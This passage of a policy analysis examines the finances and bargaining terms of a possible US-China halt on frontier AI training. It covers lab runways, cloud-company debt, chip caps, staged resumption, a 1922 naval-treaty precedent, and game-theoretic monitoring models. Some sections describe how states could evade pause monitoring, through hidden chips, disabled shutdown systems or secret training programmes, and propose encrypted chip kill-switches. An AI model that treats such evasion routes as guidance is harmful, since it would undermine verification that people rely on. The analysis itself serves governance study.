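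The same method gives a rough estimate for Anthropic. At $81 billion in annual revenue, it would have about $66 billion left after sales and marketing, assuming it spent at its early 2026 rate. Tom's Hardware reports that its five largest compute contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the chips arrive. Anthropic would therefore be about $37 billion short each year, and cancelling the SpaceXAI contract would save roughly that much.

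Anthropic could very probably survive a two-year halt. Even if its revenue fell by half and it cancelled no contracts, its shortfall over the two years would be about $140 billion, well below the cash it holds. This estimate leaves out salaries and the smaller contracts, but payments will start below the average and rise as chips arrive.

Outsiders can't calculate OpenAI's runway the same way, because it doesn't publish its cash balance or the terms of most of its contracts. If its revenue stayed at $50 billion in 2027 and it spent as much as planned, it would burn about $95 billion instead of $40 billion. Halting training and serving fewer customers than expected would reduce that spending somewhat. But the Wall Street Journal puts OpenAI's compute commitments at around $750 billion through the end of the decade. If most are as hard to cancel as Anthropic's, OpenAI would need a lot of new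 money during a halt.

### When investors no longer expect better models

At their latest valuations, Anthropic is worth about 17 times its annualised revenue and OpenAI about 25 times. Investors are paying for expected growth, much of which depends on better models. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. A mutual halt would remove the threat from rivals, but it would also prevent Anthropic from carrying out most of that plan.

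If investors valued a lab that couldn't train new models at eight times its revenue (an invented multiple), Anthropic's value would fall to about $650 billion and OpenAI's to $400 billion.

Anthropic would keep the cash it had already raised. OpenAI would still need to sell shares, and $20 billion would buy 5 percent of the company at the lower price, compared with 1.6 percent now. Its owners could probably accept that. The bigger danger is that investors would refuse to buy any shares while nobody knew when training would resume. With no halt in place, two investors have already told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved.

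Borrowing would be difficult too. OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, and Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade.

### The cloud companies' debts

The large cloud companies have borrowed heavily to build for AI. The Brussels Times reports that they issued more than $350 billion of bonds in 2026. It adds that AI-linked borrowers paid about 1.15 percentage points more in interest than the US government, compared with 0.78 for investment-grade companies in general.

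Financial sources support both figures. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had issued over $370.7 billion of US investment-grade bonds by 4 November, according to Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. The German market report *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026) traces the premiums to Goldman Sachs figures that Reuters published on 22 September, so the premiums may have changed since.

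Other counts differ. Shortly before Microsoft sold another $25 billion, Bloomberg's total was $313 billion, even though it included data centre developers as well as cloud companies.

The extra 37 basis points would cost about $1.4 billion a year on $370.7 billion of debt, an amount companies of this size can easily pay. They would have more trouble if lenders stopped funding their expansion. Goldman expects them to borrow up to $420 billion in 2027 and to pay for 35 percent of their capital spending with bonds, which implies capital spending of about $1.2 trillion. During a halt, the companies could cut that spending and improve their cash flow, but they would still owe what they had already borrowed.

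Lenders treat these companies very differently. *Microsoft's $25 billion blowout bond puts it in AI winners' circle* (Smith, Mutua and Barbuscia) reports that investors placed $115 billion of orders for Microsoft's $25 billion of bonds, while Oracle promised to limit its debt growth. In October, the cost of insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default reached a record of about $325,000 a year. Oracle also depends heavily on OpenAI, one of the labs that would need new money. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle.

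The labs' troubles could also spread to suppliers that own shares in them. Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of Anthropic and Google about 13 percent, so a fall in Anthropic's value would reduce theirs too, though both could absorb the loss.

### China's rich parents and poorer labs

Among Chinese developers, Tencent and ByteDance could wait the longest, because their main businesses don't depend on frontier models. In the third quarter of 2025, Tencent had free cash flow (what remains after running costs and investment) of 58.5 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. The Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that ByteDance planned to invest about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. That is about half the cash OpenAI expects to burn this year, and ByteDance has large advertising profits to pay for it.

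Alibaba has less financial room. It pledged 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure and was also spending heavily on a price war in fast delivery. Its free cash flow in the same quarter of 2025 was minus 21.8 billion yuan. A halt would let Alibaba cut some of its AI spending but wouldn't end the price war.

China's state support for AI is smaller and less even than people often assume. In January 2025 China set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan. That would cover OpenAI's current cash burn for about ten weeks, though Chinese labs spend far less. A much larger state fund, of 344 billion yuan, invests in chips. It could keep investing during a training halt without helping AI labs pay their staff.

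Local governments have backed some labs directly. In March 2025, investors linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu AI. Zhipu lost 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of that year. Many local governments are short of money, since their revenue from land sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024.

Other labs have relied mainly on private money. DeepSeek grew with funding from High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by its founder, and Alibaba bought about 36 percent of Moonshot in 2024. Neither lab can assume Beijing would rescue it. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company majority-owned by a state university, defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and went through a bankruptcy restructuring. Its most important business, the memory maker YMTC, survived. Beijing might similarly protect a lab's models and engineers without protecting its shareholders.

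Zhipu raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent more than eight times its revenue on research and development. If it kept losing money as fast as it did in that period, the money from its listing would last about a year. MiniMax's would last about two and a half years, excluding accounting losses that didn't use up cash. Both companies have probably increased their spending since.

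A halt could considerably reduce their losses, which come mostly from research. But they would have to rely on sales of existing models, while competitors give many similar models away. Another Chinese lab, 01.AI, stopped training its largest models in early 2025 and turned to business software, while much of its training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Smaller labs could survive a halt in a similar way, though they might not have the staff to return to frontier training afterwards.

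### Whether American losses would become Chinese gains

ChinaTalk argues that a one-sided slowdown, in which Chinese labs could keep releasing better models, would hurt American labs but wouldn't necessarily shift their lost revenue to Chinese ones.

The argument is stronger for a mutual halt. Much of the revenue American labs would lose depends on models that don't exist yet, and Chinese labs couldn't train those models either. This includes most of the $55 billion difference between OpenAI's current annualised revenue and its higher 2027 forecast. Customers also seem to switch when a better model appears. OpenAI's share of business spending on the two American labs rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent after GPT-6 came out, then fell back to the mid-30s, according to OpenRouter data in the Wall Street Journal report. A mutual halt would prevent most such launches.

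Some customers would still leave for cheaper models, but Chinese labs would gain much less money than American labs lost. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs about a thirty-sixth as much as GPT-5.5. If OpenAI and Anthropic lost a tenth of their combined annual revenue, about $13 billion, to models that cheap, Chinese labs would gain less than $400 million.

Even a customer shift too small to threaten Anthropic could keep a small Chinese lab in business. MiniMax, for example, had revenue of only $53 million in the first nine months of 2025.

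ChinaTalk's argument would be weaker under an agreement that let Chinese labs catch up with existing American models. Those labs could then compete for customers who now pay more for the best model, and charge higher prices themselves.

### Which companies would run out of money first

Small labs with large losses and no rich parent company would probably fail first. The Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax are exposed, as are American start-ups that have raised money to build a frontier model but have no product to sell. Small data centre companies with heavy debts and one or two big customers would also be at risk, especially if those customers tried to renegotiate their contracts.

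OpenAI is the most vulnerable of the large labs. It is losing money quickly and depends on investors who expect much better models. It might survive by cutting costs, renegotiating with suppliers or selling itself to a richer company. Anthropic could last two years on its cash, though its fixed contracts would make a much longer halt dangerous. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Tencent and ByteDance could wait the longest.

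The American AI sector has far more money than China's, but it has also promised far more to suppliers, so a halt would probably destroy more wealth in the United States. China's smaller labs might close sooner. Neither country would necessarily lose much AI capability. If OpenAI failed, another American company could buy its models and hire its engineers, and Alibaba or Tencent could do the same with Zhipu.

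## Pause terms that could offset the shifts

Negotiators could counter most of the shifts described so far by adding terms to a training halt. But nearly every term helps one country more than the other, so bargaining over the terms would largely decide who gains from a pause.

| Shift | Term | Whom it favours | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country adds chips faster | Stockpile cap | Depends on the rule for dividing chips | Companies hide chips or rent them abroad |
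| Accumulated chips speed up progress after the restart | Staged resumption | The leader | A government uses the reserve early |
| Better methods let small runs do more | Training threshold that falls over time | The leader, because it blocks legal catching up | Negotiators guess the rate wrongly |
| One country finds better methods | Shared research | The follower | Labs hold back their best findings |
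| One country finds better methods | Research ban | The leader, which keeps its existing secrets | Small teams continue in secret |
| One country restarts first | Notice before restart | The country that restarts more slowly | Notice sets off a rush to prepare |
| Researchers leave for the rival | Paid safety research at home | Mostly the United States, which could lose more people | Labs relabel capability work as safety work |

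### Three ways to cap chips

A stockpile cap needs a rule for dividing chips between the two countries. The main options are an equal ceiling, a fixed ratio and equal growth. The table below assumes that the United States starts with 70 units of compute and China with 10, which is close to their estimated shares of the world total. Its last column uses the earlier formula, in which each doubling of the American advantage in compute adds 3.25 months to the American lead.

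| Invented rule, after two years | United States | China | Ratio | Change in American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips for either country | 70 | 10 | 7 to 1 | None |
| Equal ceiling of 70, and China doubles every year | 70 | 40 | 1.75 to 1 | 6.5 months shorter |
| Fixed ratio, and both double once | 140 | 20 | 7 to 1 | None |
| Equal growth of 10 units a year | 90 | 30 | 3 to 1 | 4 months shorter |

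An equal ceiling would restrict only the United States until China reached it. An equal-growth rule would keep the ratio of their chip stocks fixed if both countries grew by the same percentage, but China would gain on the United States if both added the same number of chips.

A fixed ratio keeps the balance of compute but not the time each country has to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time falls during a pause because compute keeps growing. If both countries' compute stopped growing when the pause began, the catch-up time would stay at roughly 15 months instead of starting at 12 and falling. In his main example, cooperation ends at month 18.9, when the follower reaches a certain research capacity. If a cap slowed growth so that compute doubled once a year instead of twice, the follower would reach that capacity at about month 37.8. The results for the freeze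 and the cap both assume that a cheater couldn't secretly install extra chips.

A cap would also slow adoption and leave American companies unable to use chips they have already agreed to pay for. Negotiators could avoid some of this by capping only the chips available for training and letting the rest serve customers. Inspectors would then have to count the chips and also check what each one was doing, and a government that broke the agreement could switch the chips serving customers to training.

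The two countries would also dispute whose limit should cover chips in third countries. More than a third of the compute that Chinese companies can use is remote, mostly abroad. If those chips counted against the host country's limit, China could rent more of them and stay under its own limit. If they counted against China's limit, China would have to use part of it on chips that the United States could cut off.

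### The naval ratios of 1922

The closest precedent for a fixed ratio is the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in February 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The signatories scrapped ships to meet these limits and agreed, with some exceptions, not to build new ones for ten years.

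Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. In return, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed under Article XIX not to build new bases or fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Fleets are weaker far from their bases, so the ban made Japan safer in its own region than the ratio alone would have.

Competition then moved to ships that the ratio did not cover. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, and the navies built many of about the maximum size. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 restricted these ships too. It gave Japan about 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and parity in submarines. Many Japanese naval officers thought this was too little. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi,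 whose government had accepted the treaty.

In 1934 Japan demanded the same ceiling as the United States and Britain, but they refused. That December, Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

The ratio capped the size of the fleets, but it didn't keep the leader ahead. The United States built well below its limits until 1934, when Congress authorised building up to them, while Japan stayed much closer to its own. A ratio for chips could fail the United States in the same way if American companies bought fewer during a pause and China filled its quota.

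China would probably resent a ratio of 7 to 1 even more than Japan resented 5 to 3. The agreement could schedule a gradual reduction in advance, for example to 5 to 1 over five years. By the formula above, this would shorten the US lead by about 1.6 months. It would also give China less reason to leave the agreement in search of better terms.

Cheating on quality may also be easier than cheating on numbers. Several Japanese cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, and rivals could not easily tell from the outside. Chip inspectors would have a similar problem if two chips had the same official speed but differed in memory or in how well they worked with other chips.

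### Releasing chips in stages

Under staged resumption, both countries would get their accumulated compute back gradually, which could slow progress after a pause. In Gan's model, if the agreement freezes compute at its day-one level and then releases it on the old growth path, the final stretch to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months, the same as without a halt.

A partial release gives a result in between. Without a pause, compute would grow 16-fold over two years. In the table, labs get some of that growth on the day they restart after a two-year pause, and their compute then doubles every six months.

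| Compute at restart (day one = 1) | Research speed | Months to cover the stretch | Total, including the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times | 18.0 | 42.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 14.4 | 38.4 |
| 4 | 2 times | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| 8 | 2.8 times | 8.6 | 32.6 |
| 16 | 4 times | 6.5 | 30.5 |

The early releases matter most. Letting labs start with four times their original compute, a quarter of the full stock, removes almost seven of the 18 months, while releasing the other three-quarters removes fewer than five more.

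Staged resumption would favour the United States if each country restarted from its own day-one level. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and nobody to copy would need 13.4 months to reach the leader's old level, compared with 4.4 months if labs got all the new chips at once. China would also lose any benefit from adding chips faster than the United States.

A schedule for using chips that already exist is fragile, though. Suppose it holds for six months after a two-year pause and then collapses, when labs would have needed another 12 months to finish their work under it. If compute has kept growing all along, the full stock is 32 times its day-one level, and labs that use all of it can finish in 3.9 months.

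A cap on building or buying chips would remove this danger but cost customers and chipmakers more. Storing the chips would preserve the investment but leave a larger overhang if the agreement failed.

### Lowering the training threshold

A fixed limit on training compute allows better and better models as methods improve. To keep permitted models at the same level of capability, negotiators would have to lower the limit as fast as efficiency rose. If efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two.

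If efficiency actually grew sixfold a year, a run at the lowered limit after two years would still have four times the effective compute of a run at the original limit on day one. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, the run would have a quarter as much, and the agreement would ban work that the negotiators had meant to allow.

Each country would have reason to argue for the rate that suited it. China might claim that progress was slow, because small runs would be its main legal way to catch up. The two countries could have a joint laboratory build the same reference model every year and measure the compute it needed. But the result would be useful only if the laboratory had the latest methods, which are what companies most want to keep secret.

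A lower threshold might also require a tighter limit on small groups of chips. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them working at 40 percent of that speed would need about five years to reach the agreement's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the threshold fell to a ninth of that, they could reach it in less than seven months.

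### Sharing research or restricting it

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement, would require frontier developers to publish their training methods, model designs and safety techniques, but would keep customers' conversations private. If labs complied, neither country could gain a lasting lead from a secret discovery. China would gain more at first because American labs have more unpublished methods.

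Publication would not necessarily slow research. In a discussion of the scenario with the AI Futures Project, one reader objected that the first company to use a method can profit from it even if rivals see it soon afterwards. Another reader said that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has since accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

Another objection is that sharing would create a stock of dangerous methods. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and an international consortium decides which ones to ban. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that a country leaving the agreement could use all the banned methods almost immediately.

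One reader preferred to restrict knowledge to vetted researchers and place American and Chinese officials in each other's labs. This would keep discoveries from reaching other countries and small groups. But another reader replied that both governments would know about any very efficient new algorithm and could use it in secret. This arrangement might protect the American lead less than a ban that left each country with its existing secrets.

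The countries could also limit sharing to safety research, though some of it would make models more capable. An agreed list of permitted topics might reduce that problem, and funding those topics would give researchers a reason to stay in their own country's labs.

### How Plan A would undo a buildup

Plan A lets compute grow while both countries restrict AI capabilities. Forethought estimates that compute would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes a runaway acceleration in AI research about five times as fast. Together, these estimates imply that if the agreement failed, the acceleration would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. Gan's assumptions give smaller increases, of 10 and 100 times, but even these would leave very little time to respond.

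In an interview summarised in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, proposes making the growth in compute reversible by letting each country disable or destroy the other's new compute if the agreement fails. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so neither would have to bomb the other's territory to destroy them. American chips would also stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted "continue" message from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States.

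The other part of the system is ordinary monitoring. Both countries would trace existing chips through customer records, and inspectors at chip factories would make sure new ones went only to audited data centres. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the necessary monitoring technology is one to two years away. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add only 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

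Forethought identifies three main difficulties. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation when the acceleration lasted only days. A cheater might have disabled the shutdown system or prepared to defend its data centres. And the other country might decide not to destroy anything, because it would lose its own new data centres too.

Plan A's chip shares make this last problem worse for China. In 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Each also keeps a reserve in storage, in proportion to what it had before the agreement, when the United States had 80 percent and China 8. Destroying the new compute would leave only these reserves, raising the American advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1. If the United States cheated, China could punish it only by giving up most of its own gains in chips. The United States would have less to lose from punishing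 China, so the threat deters China better than it deters the United States.

The destruction would have to include chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up much of the economy. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat, and suggests having highly reliable AI systems do so automatically. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could cause enormous damage.

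Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, limiting chips and improving AI slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if this proved unsafe, but would find it very hard to destroy existing ones. The main drawback is that this route to capable AI is probably less safe, because labs would have to rely on smaller models whose reasoning is harder to read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

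A reader of the scenario proposed going further and dismantling the chip supply chain, including the factories and the machines that equip them. The reader estimated that rebuilding it and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous. Kokotajlo's team thought this might be as good as Plan A, but noted that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be worth much more if nobody else had many. The reader replied that chips wear out after about five years and that spies would probably find such a project.

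### What MIRI's agreement would add

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI relies more on preventing dangerous training and research than on reversing a buildup. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would locate existing chips, and the countries would move them into monitored facilities and track all new production. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to tell whether chips were training new models or only running old ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this monitoring. The ban on research would also cover work that made violations harder to detect.

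Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks besides the loss of the American lead, such as the loss of useful AI, leaks of sensitive information during inspections and new opportunities for authoritarian control.

An agreement between only two countries would also last for a limited time. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Under their proposal, members would offer other governments security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would pressure those that refused with sanctions and chip export controls. As a last resort, members would disrupt dangerous projects in other countries. China and the United States would lead an executive council, so each would have a say in how to respond to a third country that threatened its position.

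### Terms that make cooperation last longer

In Gan's game, cooperation can continue only while the follower's catch-up time is long enough for affordable monitoring to deter cheating. Some pause terms reduce the catch-up time required, so cooperation can continue until a later date.

| Terms in Gan's example | Catch-up time needed | Last date for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
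| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 8.89 months | Month 10.9 |
| Responding takes two months, monitoring costs half as much | 5.45 months | Month 25.4 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making cheating more attractive. In Gan's fuller simulation, it lowers the risk of catastrophe during a three-year mutual pause by 32 percent. Applying that cut to his game reduces the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Each further percentage point of risk reduction adds about two months to the agreement.

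This term could make monitoring more expensive, because inspectors would have to check the safety research as well as the pause. Gan calculates that the term still extends the agreement as long as monitoring costs rise by less than 27 percent. The increase might be small if the same inspectors could check both.

Cheaper monitoring extends cooperation in the main example to month 31.8. The game stops applying then because a secret advance could no longer overtake the leader before the scheduled restart at month 36. Cheaper monitoring would matter even more between close rivals. At the original cost, two countries with equal compute and a six-month gap cannot begin to cooperate, because the follower could catch up in 4.4 months. At half the cost, a catch-up time of 3.45 months would be long enough for cooperation.

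### Detection deadlines, restart dates and notice

Negotiators could require faster detection as the pause went on. In Gan's main example, if the leader needs one month to restart, inspectors have about 11 months to detect a secret programme that begins on the first day of the pause, 7.6 months for one that begins after a year, and 4.7 months for one that begins after two years.

A deadline would help only if inspectors could meet it reliably. Gan's minimum level of monitoring would let about two-thirds of attempted breakouts succeed. To catch 90 percent in time at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to discover a secret programme after an average of five months instead of 31 months. In Gan's example, monitoring would need to cost about 71 percent less before either country would pay for that, and 86 percent less after two years.

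An earlier restart date would be simpler. If the scheduled restart comes before the follower could catch up, the follower cannot overtake the frozen frontier. In Gan's main example, cooperation can hold until month 18.9, when the follower would need another 6.89 months to catch up. A pause of at most about 25.8 months would therefore leave no time when advancing secretly was both worthwhile and enough to overtake the leader. If responding to an alarm took two months, the limit would be about 19.8 months. The follower could still narrow the gap by cheating near the end, and Gan's game does not include the value of doing so.

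The governments could renew a short pause if inspections had gone well. China might prefer a short pause because it would not have to accept second place indefinitely. But each renewal would give both sides a chance to demand better terms, and labs might keep large clusters idle in case the talks failed.

Requiring notice before a restart would reduce the advantage of restarting first. If labs needed two months to prepare, a two-month notice period would let both countries restart on the same day. The agreement could also require companies to report early signs of a restart, such as moving chips from serving customers to large training clusters, so that inspectors could check whether a government had started preparing before it gave notice.

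A long notice period also gives both sides time to prepare for competition. Japan designed its largest battleships, the Yamato class, while the naval treaties were in force, and began building the first one in 1937, after the treaties lapsed. A shorter period would leave less time to prepare, but also less time for diplomats to save the agreement.

### What could bring China in

A freeze that preserved the American lead might need to offer China something in return, as Article XIX did for Japan. Gan does not include side payments, but adding one to his main example suggests how large they could be. Suppose the leader pays the follower 0.1, on a scale where cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing to each country, but only after inspectors confirm that the follower has complied. Cooperation could then last until about month 22 instead of month 18.9. A payment of 0.2 would extend it to about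 month 26. Above about 0.24, the leader would gain too little from cooperation to justify the monitoring that deters its own cheating, and the agreement could not begin.

Chip sales might be a better form of payment than cash, because American companies would profit from them. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November would increase Chinese companies' compute by about a fifth. By the earlier formula, that would shorten the American lead by just under a month. Washington could sell them in batches after successful inspections and require China to install them in monitored data centres. It might also insist on a way to disable them, though Beijing already worries that American chips could contain hidden controls.

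Access to older American models would help Chinese companies and hospitals without giving them more chips, but it could also help Chinese labs catch up. If access let China close half of a 7-point gap at once, China's catch-up time in Gan's simple formula would fall from 12 months to about eight. The United States could limit this by running the models on American servers instead of handing over their parameters, but China would then depend on a service that Washington could turn off. Washington already did this in June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models.

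In return, the United States would probably want a full list of China's chips, including smuggled and rented ones, and inspections of data centres inside China. It would also want limits on distillation and on training runs that would let China legally reach the American level. China could reasonably ask for the same access to American data centres and for a written commitment from Washington to relax its export controls.

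Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Going first might show that the offer was sincere, but until China accepted, the United States would face the risks of a one-sided slowdown.

China would also have to judge whether an American president could keep his promises. Friedman notes that American labs and data centres are privately owned, that Congress controls legislation and spending, and that companies could challenge the terms in court. A law or a ratified treaty would be more reliable than a president's promise but would take longer. Meanwhile, the two governments could exchange one batch of chips for inspections of one group of data centres, so that either could stop without having given up much.
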